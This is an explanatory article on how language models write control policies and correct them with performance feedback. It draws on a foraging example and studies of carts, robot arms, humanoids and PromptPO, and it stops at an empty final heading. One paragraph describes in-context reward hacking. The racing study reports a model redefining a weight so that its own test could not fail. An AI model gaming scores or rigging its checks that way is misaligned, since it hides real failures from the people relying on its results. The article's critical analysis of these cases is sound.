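# How language models correct the policies they write, using performance feedback

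## Policies written by language models and how wrong rules get into them

In reinforcement learning and robotics, a policy maps what an agent observes (a position, a speed, the cards on the table) to its next action. Often it is a neural network that a training algorithm has adjusted over thousands or millions of trials. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can instead read a description of the task and write the policy as rules in plain words or as a program, before the agent has acted. Carvalho and Nolfi (2025), in *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement*, had models write controllers for a cart that balances a pole, first as a general strategy, then as IF-THEN-ELSE rules, then as Python code. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, asked models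 for Python policies for mazes, robot arms and insulin dosing.

The first draft of a policy usually contains some wrong rules. The common remedy is to repeatedly run the policy, score it, return the score to the model and ask for a revision. Whether this removes a wrong rule depends a good deal on how the rule got into the policy.

### A policy with five rules

In a small invented game, a forager lives in a hut at the start of a path of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from the hut. A bush with three red berries grows at cell 3 and a bush with three blue berries at cell 6. The forager starts with 20 units of energy. Each turn, it can walk one cell, pick one berry, put down everything it carries or wait, and each of these actions uses one unit. Reaching the hut restores its energy to 20. Each berry put down in the hut scores one point. The game ends after 25 turns, or sooner if the forager runs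 out of energy away from the hut.

A model that has read this description might write:

1. At the hut with berries in hand, put them down.
2. If energy is less than the distance to the hut, walk towards the hut.
3. At a bush with ripe berries, pick one, unless the berries are red, because red berries are poisonous.
4. At a bare bush, wait for the berries to grow back.
5. Otherwise, walk away from the hut.

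Each line of the policy is a rule that pairs a condition with an action. On each turn, the first rule whose condition holds determines the action. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish, and its return is the total reward, R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, where rₜ is the reward on turn t and n is the number of turns. Most environments involve some chance, so experimenters usually average the return over several rollouts.

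This game has no randomness, so one rollout is enough. The forager walks past the red bush, reaches cell 6 on turn 6, picks three blue berries by turn 9, and then waits. After turn 14 it has 6 units of energy and is 6 cells from home, which is just enough, but rule 2 requires *less than* 6, so it waits one more turn. It sets off on turn 16 with 5 units and collapses at cell 1, still carrying the three berries, for a return of 0.

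A rule that lowers performance on the task is maladaptive. Rules 2, 3 and 4 are all maladaptive, but a return of 0 does not show which rules are at fault.

### The refinement loop

One cycle of running the policy, reporting the result and receiving a revision is a refinement round. In notation:

πₖ₊₁ = M(p, (π₀, R̄₀, c₀), …, (πₖ, R̄ₖ, cₖ))

Here M is the language model, p is the task description, πₖ is the policy from round k, and R̄ₖ is that policy's mean return. The optional term cₖ is a reflection, the model's written explanation of why the policy scored as it did. The model writes the first policy, π₀, from the task description alone.

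Systems differ in how much of this history they keep. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, shows the model only the latest program and its feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill sample several candidate policies per round, have the model reflect on the best one, and keep each earlier round's best policy and reflection in the prompt. Carvalho and Nolfi give the model the current, previous and best policies with their scores, plus the last 20 steps of sensor and motor data from one run. The basic pattern is older than these systems, and Gallego places it in the line of Self-Refine and Reflexion, two 2023 methods in which a model revises its work using written comments.

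The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same from round to round, so the literature calls the model "frozen". Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, classify such methods as "inference refinement", meaning improvement during use with no change to the parameters. Only two pieces of text change, the policy and the record of earlier attempts in the prompt. Anything the model has found out about the forager's game exists only in that text. If the record were deleted, the next draft would be as likely as the first to allow poisonous berries.

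The content of feedback matters as much as its frequency. Scalar feedback is a single number, usually the mean return, which is 0 for the forager. Diagnostic feedback also describes how the policy behaved, through further measures, traces or error messages. For the forager, it would show six turns of waiting at a bare bush, then a collapse at cell 1 with three berries in hand. In self-critique, the model rereads its own rules and judges them without any results from a run.

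*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a system whose diagnostic feedback gives the model the rule that decided a dangerous move, the actions that rule allowed, and the one that led to the worst case. The feedback never includes the best action, because the model could then simply hard-code that one decision.

A higher return also doesn't prove that a policy is better. If the scoring has a loophole, successive revisions can raise the score while the policy's real quality stagnates or falls. This is called in-context reward hacking when it happens over rounds of refinement with the model's weights unchanged.

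### Where the wrong rules come from

Carvalho and Nolfi attribute maladaptive rules to hallucinations, reasoning errors and incomplete problem descriptions. The forager's policy contains one rule from each source.

Rule 3 depends on a claim the model made up, that red berries are poisonous. The description doesn't say this, and in the game red berries are worth exactly as much as blue ones. A rule that depends on a made-up fact, object or function is a hallucinated rule. This one is hard to catch from rollouts, because a forager that obeys it never touches a red berry, so its rollouts never show what one is worth. Finding the error takes a run that breaks the rule, or someone who can read the game's code.

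Other invented details cause an error as soon as the program runs. *Voyager* (2023), an early agent that played the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write code, made both kinds of mistake. GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, which the game does not accept, and it sometimes called functions that the programming interface did not contain. A call to a missing function stops the program with an error message that identifies the function. Gallego's system checks for such crashes before it scores a program. It runs each new program for 50 steps and, if the program fails, sends the error back to the model for another try, up to three times. This check would miss a false belief about berries, because the program could act on it without crashing.

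Rule 2 is a reasoning error, because the description contains everything needed to get it right. A step costs one unit of energy, so a forager with less energy than distance can no longer reach the hut. The wording "no more than" would have worked in this game. Because the mistake contradicts information the model already has, careful rereading could in principle expose it, as could a trace that ends one cell short of the door. In a published example, Carvalho and Nolfi's cart, one model's first policy had sensible-looking rules about the pole's angle, the cart's position and the speeds of both, but the model had arranged them so that only the angle rules ever ran. A log of which rules fired would have shown this immediately, whereas the score showed only that the pole soon fell.

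Rule 4 is a guess, because the description leaves out how long a stripped bush stays bare. If the true figure is 50 turns, twice the length of the game, then waiting is useless, but the only way to find that out is to watch a bush. A problem is underspecified when its description omits something a good policy depends on. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. Carvalho and Nolfi left out the length of the pole and the strength of the motor, arguing that nobody can list every relevant variable of a physical body. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill withheld the environment's dynamics, meaning how it responds to each action, because they wanted to compare the model with learning algorithms that start without them. Written instructions for office work also have gaps, and *PolicyBank* (2026) separates failures caused by these gaps from failures of ability.

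These origins are easier to tell apart in an invented game than in practice. In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) examined failed programs for robot arms and found, among other faults, steps in an unworkable order. Some programs for putting rubbish in a bin, for example, opened the gripper before moving to the bin. This fault was common mainly when the instruction named only an object and an action ("throw the rubbish") and much rarer when it also gave the purpose, so a gap in the instruction seems to have triggered what looks like a plain reasoning error. The first policy for opening a door in *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026) is just as hard to classify. It assumed motion in a straight line, which could be a false belief about doors or a guess about this one.

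The broad use of the word "hallucination" adds to the confusion. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, apply it to nearly anything wrong with generated code, including missed corner cases, incorrect conditions and security holes. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also includes faulty logic. By that standard, the forager's rule 2 is a hallucination too. The narrow sense, which covers only invented facts, is more useful for studying revision because correcting an invented fact requires different evidence from correcting an arithmetic error.

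One bad rule can also hide the benefit of fixing another. With only rule 2 corrected, the forager gets home with three blue berries, for a return of 3. Removing the ban on red berries as well leaves the return at 3, because the forager picks the three red berries at cell 3 and then waits beside the bare bush until it must turn back. Removing the waiting rule instead of the ban also leaves the return at 3. The forager harvests both bushes and scores 6 only when both rules are removed. A model that tried these two repairs one at a time and saw only the return would have no reason to keep either.

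### Knowing a rule and using it

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, offer evidence that a language model may not write a sound policy for a game even when it has the rules right. They studied language models as players in a stylised race to develop AI. In each round, every company chooses Safe, which advances it by 1, or Unsafe, which advances it by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then ends with probability 0.2 per round. The company in front wins a prize of 100, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The setback is more likely the more often the company has played Unsafe.

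Before interpreting any player's moves, Pham and colleagues tested whether a model could follow the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with about seven billion parameters, 41 questions in several wordings and scored 685 answers.

| What the question required | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Looking up the payoff of a single round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
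| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could correctly reproduce the rule that Unsafe play advances a company by 1.5 and still get the company's position wrong. Arithmetic was part of the problem, since accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6% when the prompt included a calculator's result. It was probably not the whole problem, because about a quarter of the answers were wrong even with the verified figure in the prompt. These percentages describe one small model in one game and are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 would score. The gap between recalling the rules and tracking positions is the more useful finding, because this model would have scored nearly full marks on a test of rule recall alone.

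A related failure comes one step later, when the model works out the right answer and then does something else. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had a model, Gemma2 27B, choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, using a standard algorithm that it had to write out and compute. Its written reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it did not reliably act on it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports both failures in poker agents. Of the errors examined, 37.8% began with a bad estimate of the hand's chance of winning. In another 33.4%, the agent gave plausible numbers and the correct rule, then announced a decision that did not follow from them, typically a more timid one. The remainder were close calls.

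Writing a policy as code largely prevents the model from misapplying its own rules during play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ordinary Python interpreter can execute an algorithm that the model wrote but could not follow. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) give a sense of the possible benefit in *AutoHarness*, reporting that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition came from illegal moves. They had the same model write complete policies for simpler, one-player games, as programs that run without consulting the model. Such a program can contain a bad rule, but it applies its rules consistently throughout a game. A model must read and apply a policy in words afresh at every turn, so when the policy scores badly, the rule may be wrong or the model may have misapplied a good one.

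However, the interpreter doesn't help the model while it is writing. To notice that the forager's second rule fails, the model has to simulate the turns itself, subtracting energy and counting cells until the two numbers cross. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got this kind of bookkeeping right 22.2% of the time.

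## Controlling simulated bodies and robots

It is hard for a language model to work out step by step what a rule will lead to, but once the policy has run, the model can read a record of what happened instead. Carvalho and Nolfi tested how well this works when a model controls simulated carts, pendulums and cars, where the record consists mostly of columns of numbers.

### From a description to a controller

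In Carvalho and Nolfi's main task, a controller balances a pole hinged to the top of a cart on a track. It reads the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast the pole is swinging, then pushes the cart left or right. The return is the number of time steps the pole stays up, with a maximum of 500. A model might have memorised this textbook exercise, so the researchers disguised it. One variant renames the two actions from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2. A second variant also rescales all four readings to run from −50 to 50.

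The model starts from a description of the body, the goal, the readings, the actions and the conditions that end a run. It drafts a strategy and rules before writing any code because asking for Python straight away gave poor programs in early trials, which the paper mentions but does not report in detail. If the code crashes, the model has up to ten attempts to repair it.

Carvalho and Nolfi then ran the cart policy 20 times from random starting positions. In a fourth prompt, they gave the model the scores, the earlier policies and the end of one run. They asked it to check whether its assumptions were true, to pick out some observations and judge whether the action was right, and then to update the rules or start from scratch. They repeated the cycle 100 times for the cart, 500 times for a version with continuously variable force, and 50 times for four other tasks. They ran every condition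 ten times. For the cart they compared five open models of 70 to 123 billion parameters, and they used the best two for the other tasks.

### One wrong rule and its replacement

The paper prints excerpts from one run by Qwen2.5, a model with 72 billion parameters, on the rescaled cart. This is the run whose first policy acted only on the pole's angle. Its leading rules pushed the cart towards the side the pole was leaning to, which sensibly brings the cart back under the pole. But the Python version stops at the first rule that applies, so it reached the rules about swinging only when the angle was exactly zero. The policy averaged 49.85.

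At one step in the trace, the pole leaned left by one unit while swinging right at a speed of 33. The policy responded only to the lean and pushed left, which made the pole swing right faster. This was a reasoning error, because the model had written a rule for fast swings but put it where it could hardly ever run.

In its reflection, Qwen2.5 identified the general problem, that the strategy handled high swing speeds badly, but got many details wrong. It described a pole at −7 as tilting right, although the task description defines negative values as left. Later, discussing the same trace, it expected a push to the left to slow a cart that was already moving left. Carvalho and Nolfi found similar misreadings in every replication.

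The first revision added swing speed to the leading rules, which fixed the original fault. It also added a harmful rule to push left if the pole leans right but is swinging right at 5 or less. In the next trace, the pole leans right throughout. Each push to the left speeds up its fall by 5 or 6 units and each push to the right slows it by 3 to 5, so over 19 moves the angle rises from 9 to 26, past the limit of 25. The mean return had still more than doubled, to 116.1, so the score alone did not show that the new rule was harmful.

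The published prompt appears to pair this trace with the wrong rules. It attributes the trace to a third, simpler rule set, under which all 19 moves should have gone right because the angle was always above 5, but eight went left. All 19 fit the second rule set, so the records were apparently off by one, and the model was judging its newest rules by the results of older ones. The model still reached 296.55 and then 500.

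The final policy pushes right when the pole leans right or swings right fast, and it no longer has the rule that pushed away from a slow lean. The printed excerpt omits the reflection just before this version, so it doesn't show whether the model had identified the problem or just dropped the rule while rewriting everything around it. The threshold for a fast swing started at 10 and ended at 5. It was always a guess, because the right value depends on the pole's length and the motor's strength, and the description gives neither.

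Carvalho and Nolfi conclude that feedback lets a model "identify and eliminate maladaptive control rules". This run supports "eliminate" better than "identify".

### What the scores add

For most replications, the paper reports scores but doesn't give a rule-by-rule account. The table gives the mean return of the first policy and of the best policy found in 100 rounds, averaged over ten replications.

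| Model | Renamed actions: first | Best | Rescaled readings too: first | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 12.6 | 495.8 | 18.6 | 472.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 74.5 | 484.5 | 71.2 | 495.8 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8.8 | 429.5 | 41.5 | 415.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 43.1 | 425.3 | 18.3 | 500.0 |
| GPT-oss (120B) | 344.3 | 500.0 | 246.0 | 500.0 |

The averages hide some failures. On the easier disguise, three of Qwen2.5's ten replications never reached 500, and one of them never scored above 66.85 in 100 rounds of feedback. Four of GPT-oss's ten first drafts on the same task already scored 500, so they needed no correction.

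On the other five tasks, nearly all the first drafts were useless, but later ones were often good. The last column gives typical results for reinforcement learning, quoted by Carvalho and Nolfi. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compare policies written by language models with reinforcement learning at length, on 19 tasks.

| Task | GPT-oss: first → best | Qwen2.5: first → best | Reinforcement learning |
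| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swing up a two-bar arm | −500 → −77 | −500 → −108 | −138 |
| Balance a pole with variable force | 12 → 739 | 5 → 830 | 950 |
| Drive out of a valley, variable force | −100 → 95 | −56 → 62 | 90 |
| Drive out of a valley, three actions | −200 → −112 | −200 → −166 | −110 |
| Swing up a pendulum and hold it | −1,725 → −190 | −1,335 → −912 | −263 |

The best of 50 or 100 attempts would beat the first even if the model learned nothing. Carvalho and Nolfi controlled for this by withholding all earlier policies, scores and traces from a smaller GPT-oss model with 20 billion parameters on the pendulum task, and its performance fell drastically. Withholding only the traces, or only the best earlier policy, reduced performance moderately, while withholding the previous policy made no statistically significant difference. Traces of 20 steps worked better than traces of 5,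 50 or 100.

Carvalho and Nolfi used the same small model to test the effect of a gap in the task description. The original pendulum prompt did not explain which way a positive force turns the pendulum. If the model guesses wrong, every rule that depends on the direction pushes the wrong way. Adding the missing information improved the results substantially. Both versions had the full refinement loop, so the improvement suggests that the loop did not reliably recover this information on its own. Carvalho and Nolfi present the model's ability to cope without it as a strength, which is true to some extent.

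### Editing a few lines or rewriting the program

Qwen2.5 changed most of its rules in every round, so we can't tell from the log how much any one change contributed. Complete rewrites are easier to interpret when the feedback points to a particular fault. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote a new controller for a simulated robot arm after each trial. The agent received camera images, a log of how far the arm had got, and the current source code. Before writing, it had to decide whether the main fault was in the vision, the control logic or the numerical settings.

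In one task the arm had to pick up a cola can. The first controller looked for something silver, but the simulated can is red, so the arm stalled for all 1,000 steps. The agent worked out the mistake and searched for red instead, but then the arm headed for the bin, because the bin has a small red marker and the program was averaging the position of every red pixel. Keeping only the largest red patch fixed this, and the controller then succeeded in 20 out of 20 randomised repeats. This is good evidence that the agent removed a wrong rule, because the code that searched for silver caused a specific failure (no detection at all), and that failure disappeared when the code did.

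Stacking one cube on another took longer. In its first versions, the agent adjusted the arm's movements and never succeeded. It then suspected that the problem was in the vision. It had used the standard formula for turning a pixel into a position, but this simulator's camera follows a different convention, so one sign was wrong. A second conversion had a related fault. Correcting both cut the error in locating the cubes, which is measured independently of the task score, from 5–8 cm to less than 2 cm. The success rate rose to 45% with these fixes and reached 91% by the twentieth version.

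The remaining failures all occurred because the gripper's fingers knocked the lower cube while putting down the upper one. The agent correctly identified this cause but never found a way to avoid it. The choice of agent also mattered a great deal, since OpenAI's Codex failed all three of Kumar's tasks given the same number of attempts.

Rewriting the whole policy can also destroy rules that worked. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), an agent navigates simulated worlds by following an ordered list of written rules. To avoid this problem, the system adds one to three new rules to the end of the list for each failure. It keeps the list short by deleting any rule that has not fired in 20 episodes, but this may delete a useful rule that didn't fire only because another rule blocked it. In Qwen2.5's first cart policy, for example, this method might have deleted the rules about swinging and kept the rules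 that blocked them.

*HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) writes control programs for a humanoid robot and corrects them with small edits. The robot has to squeeze through gates, press a button, or push or lift a box. The program sets where the robot walks, where it puts its hands and how high it holds its body, and a separate, fixed controller turns those commands into joint movements. The language model, GPT-5.4, is given no example programs or demonstrations.

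HuGo tests each program from 100 starting positions and picks the first failed run. The model writes a short program to analyze that run. This program returns a numerical summary and chooses some of the ten video frames given to the model. The model uses the summary and frames to write a diagnosis, without access to the overall success rate, and then changes only the lines it identifies as faulty.

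HuGo keeps an edit only if it raises the success rate. Otherwise, HuGo records the edit, its score and a diagnosis of its failure in a history, and the model tries a different edit to the same program. A successful edit clears the history, and three failures in a row end the process. Choi and colleagues stop there because small changes can't always fix a program's basic approach. On the box-pushing task, for instance, some programs pushed the box straight towards the target, while others lined up with one face of the box at a time and rarely finished within the time limit. Small edits seldom turn one approach into another, so HuGo starts from scratch ten times and keeps the best result. Each attempt costs about $1.10.

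The table gives the success rates (%) of the best of ten programs, before and after refinement, on 100 new starting positions. The first joint controller follows commands more precisely than the second, SONIC. SONIC cannot lower the body while walking, so it was not tested on the low gates.

| Task | First controller: before | After | SONIC: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low gates | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
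| Narrow gates | 67.2 | 96.2 | 65.9 | 97.5 |
| Push a button | 73.9 | 80.0 | 48.7 | 85.8 |
| Push a box | 49.3 | 89.3 | 46.3 | 61.8 |
| Lift a box | 44.6 | 75.9 | 11.0 | 24.9 |

These are solid gains, and the new starting positions mean that they don't come from tailoring the programs to the test runs. The scores don't show how individual rules were corrected, but the hardware experiment does so for one rule. A button-pressing program succeeded in 90% of simulated runs but only 20% of runs on a physical robot. The model's diagnosis was that the hand stopped a few centimetres short, so it moved the target point slightly inwards, and later moved it further and lengthened the press. Success rose to 50%, 60% and then 90%, with ten trials at each stage. In simulation, the hand had reached its target. The fault came from a detail of the real robot, so rereading the program would not have revealed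 it.

A bad rule can survive this process, as one did in the box-lifting program. The program often moved the robot's hands straight to the width of the box without first leaving room around it, so they hit the sides. With SONIC, which places the hands less accurately, this pushed the box off its stand. The model noted that the box fell but never linked the fall to the path of the arms, so it never edited that part. When Choi and colleagues added a short hint about the geometry, the model wrote the correct rule, and the success rate rose from 24.9% to 72.3%. Kumar's agent, by contrast, identified the cause of its problem with the cubes but couldn't find a fix.

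Choi and colleagues varied what the model saw but did not compare local edits with full rewrites, so it remains unclear how much of HuGo's improvement comes from editing locally. The starting programs almost always failed. Refining them with numbers alone raised the average success rate to 30.3%, compared with 30.6% for only evenly spaced frames, 32.0% for only frames chosen by the model, and 52.6% for the combination. The researchers take this as evidence that images are necessary, but either selection of frames on its own barely improved on numbers. With five runs per task and standard deviations as high as 46 points, the ranking may not be stable.

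### Testing the policy's intermediate steps

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, look for faults inside the policy's calculations. The language model, GPT-5-mini, writes a policy as a chain of named quantities, such as the distance from the centre of a racing track or the target speed. It specifies which quantities affect which, but leaves the strength of each effect as an adjustable weight. Imitation learning then sets the weights so that the policy's actions match one demonstration as closely as possible. A person with a joystick demonstrated a racing game, and a motion planner demonstrated opening a door.

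During a run, the system records every observation, intermediate quantity, weight and action in a table with one row per time step. Before seeing any results, the model writes down how a sensible policy should behave and turns each expectation into a small test program. The tests run on the whole table and return short answers, so the model can revise the policy without having to read the table itself. Because the model writes the tests from the policy's code and the table's column names, it can miss faults it wouldn't anticipate from them.

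One test measured how often the car steered back towards the centre after leaving the track. In a run of 1,000 steps, the car was off the track for 74 and steered towards the centre in only 14.9% of those. The policy had a rule for steering to the centre, but other influences on the steering usually outweighed it. The model added a term that strengthens this rule in proportion to how far off the track the car is. The repair is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues do not report the percentage after the change, so there is no confirmation that it worked.

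Another rule went through three revisions. The policy was supposed to lower its target speed when the wheels slipped, so the weight on slip should have been negative, but after imitation learning it was +0.17. A second test showed that the program calculated its target speed exactly as written, which ruled out a coding mistake. The model concluded that the average wheel reading, which it was using to measure slip, mostly reflected the car's speed. It subtracted the car's speed from the reading, but the weight rose to +3.84. It then ignored negative values, and the weight rose to +6.61. Finally, it compressed large values and redefined the weight as −|η|, which cannot be positive, where η is the number that training adjusts.

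After that, the weight could no longer be positive, so the test was bound to pass. The fitted value was −0.0039. The compressed measure has a different scale, which makes the weights hard to compare, but such a small value may mean the demonstration contained little evidence for slowing down when the wheels slip. If so, the last revision prevented that evidence from overturning the model's assumption, and the resulting rule had almost no effect.

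The door-opening policy changed more clearly. The original version's assumption of straight-line motion made the gripper drift upwards. The first revision moved the gripper in an arc towards the handle but didn't pull the handle, and later revisions did both. The smallest distance between the handle and its target position fell by about 80%.

In the racing game, refinement raised the mean return after imitation learning from 766.5 to 882.0, close to the human driver's 871.0. Refinement mostly adjusted the first draft's strategies and added new ones. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the strategies into categories by hand, the refined policy had all ten of the first draft's categories and two more. After 2,000 practice runs of reinforcement learning, which retuned its weights but left its structure unchanged, the first draft reached 901.1, about the same as the refined policy reached after 404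 runs. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the first structure as inconsistent with the demonstration, not inherently wrong.

Their ablation compares three kinds of feedback over four revisions. When the model received test results, the return stayed above 839 throughout. When it received the whole table instead, the return dropped to 415.4 at the second revision before recovering, and the prompts were about four times as long. When it received no results from a run, its revisions moved the policy further from the demonstration and the return collapsed.

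## Replacing reinforcement learning on nineteen tasks

Carvalho and Nolfi left a few details out of their task descriptions, but Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill left out much more. Their method, Prompted Policy Optimization (PromptPO), gives the model Python code that defines what the agent observes, which actions it can take and how the environment calculates reward. The prompt contains nothing about how the environment responds to an action. For example, a model that has to steer a ball through a maze gets the positions of the ball and the goal but no map of the walls.

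The first policies therefore depend on guesses. Feedback can correct a wrong guess, but the right answer could also come from the model's training data, or the model could write so many policies that one happens to be correct.

### How PromptPO works

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill used Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The procedure has five steps, and steps 2 to 5 repeat:

1. The model writes an evaluation function, a short program that reads the record of one rollout and returns a few statistics, such as the lowest, highest and average value of some quantity that affects the reward.
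2. The model writes ten candidate policies. Each is a Python class that takes an observation and returns an action.
3. PromptPO runs all ten in the environment and calculates their returns and statistics.
4. PromptPO keeps the candidate with the highest mean return. The model writes a reflection of three or four sentences that compares it with the best policies of earlier rounds.
5. The winning policy and the reflection join the history in the prompt, and the model writes the next candidates.

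If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and writes the program again.

The statistics matter because the model in PromptPO revises a policy using summaries of whole rollouts and never works through them move by move. Most reinforcement learning algorithms, by contrast, adjust their estimate of how good each move was. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that current models would struggle to reason over hundreds or thousands of moves one at a time.

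The reflection mainly ranks the policy against earlier attempts. Its first sentence must state whether the policy did better or worse, or that it did poorly if the return is very low, but the prompt doesn't require the model to identify which rule was at fault. The history also omits the nine losing candidates from each round, so if one of them ran into a trap that the winner happened to avoid, the model has no record of it.

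### Where it matched reinforcement learning and where it didn't

In each environment, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compared PromptPO with the best of the reinforcement learning algorithms they had trained there, averaging over three random seeds. The comparison is fairly demanding in the gridworlds, where they tried 81 settings of PPO, a widely used algorithm, on every board. It is less demanding in the three control problems taken from real life, where they compared PromptPO only with PPO.

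PromptPO's return was at least as high as reinforcement learning's in 15 of the 19 environments. It was more sample-efficient in 14, needing fewer steps in the environment, and more than ten times as efficient in 11 of those. These counts leave out the cost of running the language model. Some of the figures below come from a web post with nearly the same title as the paper, *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?* (2026).

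| Environments | PromptPO compared with the best reinforcement learning result |
| --- | --- |
| NoiseWorld (five random gridworlds) | Same return, on average with less than a tenth of the steps |
| Point Maze (steer a ball to a goal) | Same return with about a seventh of the steps |
| Meta-World (four robot-arm tasks) | Higher return on one; same return on three, on average with less than a seventh of the steps |
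| Insulin dosing and motorway traffic | Higher return within the training budget |
| Pandemic lockdowns | More than 60 times as sample-efficient |
| MuJoCo: Reacher | Return at least as high, with far fewer steps |
| MuJoCo: Swimmer | Similar return after many more steps |
| MuJoCo: Hopper, Ant, Half-Cheetah, Inverted Pendulum | Lower return |

The total of 15 includes two gridworlds where PromptPO and reinforcement learning tied because both failed.

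All four losses came in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the policy sets the torque on each joint. In Meta-World, the policy only sets the direction in which the gripper should move. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill conclude that PromptPO has trouble with fine-grained continuous control. That is probably part of the explanation, but Reacher and Swimmer also require torques, and PromptPO did not lose on either.

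In every robotics task, the model wrote a proportional controller, which pushes harder the further the body is from a target. Later rounds tuned the controller's settings but kept the design. This design suits an arm that has to reach a button, but the right target for a running robot is less obvious. If the design was at fault, feedback on the return didn't lead the model to abandon it.

A newer model did better on a similar problem. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, write policies with GPT-6 Astra. The agent could read the environment's source code and run up to 1,600 trial episodes. One task was to control a two-legged walker with motors at its hips and knees. In early rollouts, the walker fell when its body moved ahead of its supporting foot before the next step. The agent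 lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, so the supporting knee could respond at lower speeds and the legs could switch earlier. The walker then stayed upright for all 1,600 steps of the published example.

The final walking programs averaged 295.6, compared with 208.8 for PPO, but DreamerV3, a stronger algorithm, scored higher. Developing the programs also took many steps. The agent needed about 530,000 to reach a return that PPO reached in 633,000, whereas on most of the other 15 tasks it needed a small fraction of the steps PPO did.

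### Filling in what the description leaves out

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill invented NoiseWorld so that the model couldn't rely on having seen the environment before. The agent crosses a 10 × 10 board from the top left to the bottom right, losing 1 point per step and gaining 1,000 at the goal. Each cell has a numbered type. Some types are walls, some hold the agent in place with a certain probability, some may send it back to the start, and some end the game with a 1,000-point penalty. The model gets the numbered board but not the meanings of the numbers.

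The model responded by writing programs that find out. They estimated from experience how often each kind of move succeeds, then used a standard planning method such as Dijkstra's algorithm or value iteration to choose a route, and planned again at every step. Value iteration repeatedly applies this equation until the values settle:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) [r + V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from cell s, a is a move, r is the reward for that move, and the sum runs over the cells s′ where the agent might end up. P̂ is the estimated probability of each outcome. Suppose six of ten attempts to leave a sticky cell have succeeded. The estimate is then 0.6, and leaving such a cell takes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 steps on average instead of 1. A detour that adds two steps is faster on average only if it avoids more than three of these cells.

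PromptPO found its best NoiseWorld policies before the model had received any feedback, so the programs must have gathered their experience while they were running. The model doesn't need to know what a type 2 cell does if its program can measure it, so the program can correct a wrong guess without the refinement loop.

However, a program can't learn about a deadly cell this way within one rollout, because the first visit ends the game. Sampling a variety of candidate programs can help, since some will happen to avoid the cell and score higher. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill credit PromptPO's success in NoiseWorld to the many different policies it samples.

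In Point Maze, the researchers first used a standard maze whose layout appears in the public documentation. The model reproduced the layout from memory, without internet access, though nothing in the prompt supported it. The researchers then drew a new maze to make the model explore. The recalled layout was useful only because it was correct for the standard maze. In the new maze, a policy built on it would have contained hallucinated rules.

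Memorization is harder to rule out in the other tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge that most of their environments are public and probably appear in the training data. A language model may also have learned a good deal about insulin or lockdowns in general, which PPO has to learn by trial and error. They defend the uneven comparison by arguing that someone with a control problem is free to choose a method that already includes this knowledge.

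Zhang and colleagues tested the value of a full description more directly by giving the same agent 16 tasks with and without the environment's source code. The agent could experiment in both cases. It scored higher with the code on eight tasks, lower on three and the same on five. The largest difference was on the two-legged walker, where the average score fell from 295.6 to 236.0 without the code and scores varied much more between runs.

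Sometimes the code helped without raising the main score. In a gridworld of four rooms, the agent succeeded every time with or without the code. But the code showed that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so the policy written with it could infer walls the agent hadn't yet observed, and it finished in 28.4 moves on average instead of 34.4.

The description mattered far more when the agent couldn't experiment. In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues gave it only recordings of earlier attempts, few of which were complete successes. Its policies finished all four chores in 92.3% of episodes when it had the source code and 3.0% when it didn't. The recorded reward showed that something had gone right but not which object had reached its goal, and the code made that clear. On six instruction-following tasks, the source code was enough for perfect scores without recordings or trial runs.

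These comparisons may understate the value of a description. The tasks are well-known public benchmarks, so the model may have seen the code in training even when the prompt leaves it out.

In NoiseWorld, PromptPO also needed information that it did not get from memory or experiment. On two of the five boards, the agent earns the 1,000 points only if it visits two special cells in the right order before reaching the goal, which ends the game. Visiting only one of the cells, or both in the wrong order, earns nothing extra, so the return gives no sign of partial progress. The forager's game had a similar problem, since two repairs helped only when made together. Neither PromptPO nor reinforcement learning found a near-optimal policy for these NoiseWorld boards. PromptPO solved the task after Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill added a description of two flags that record progress through the sequence.

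### What refinement adds

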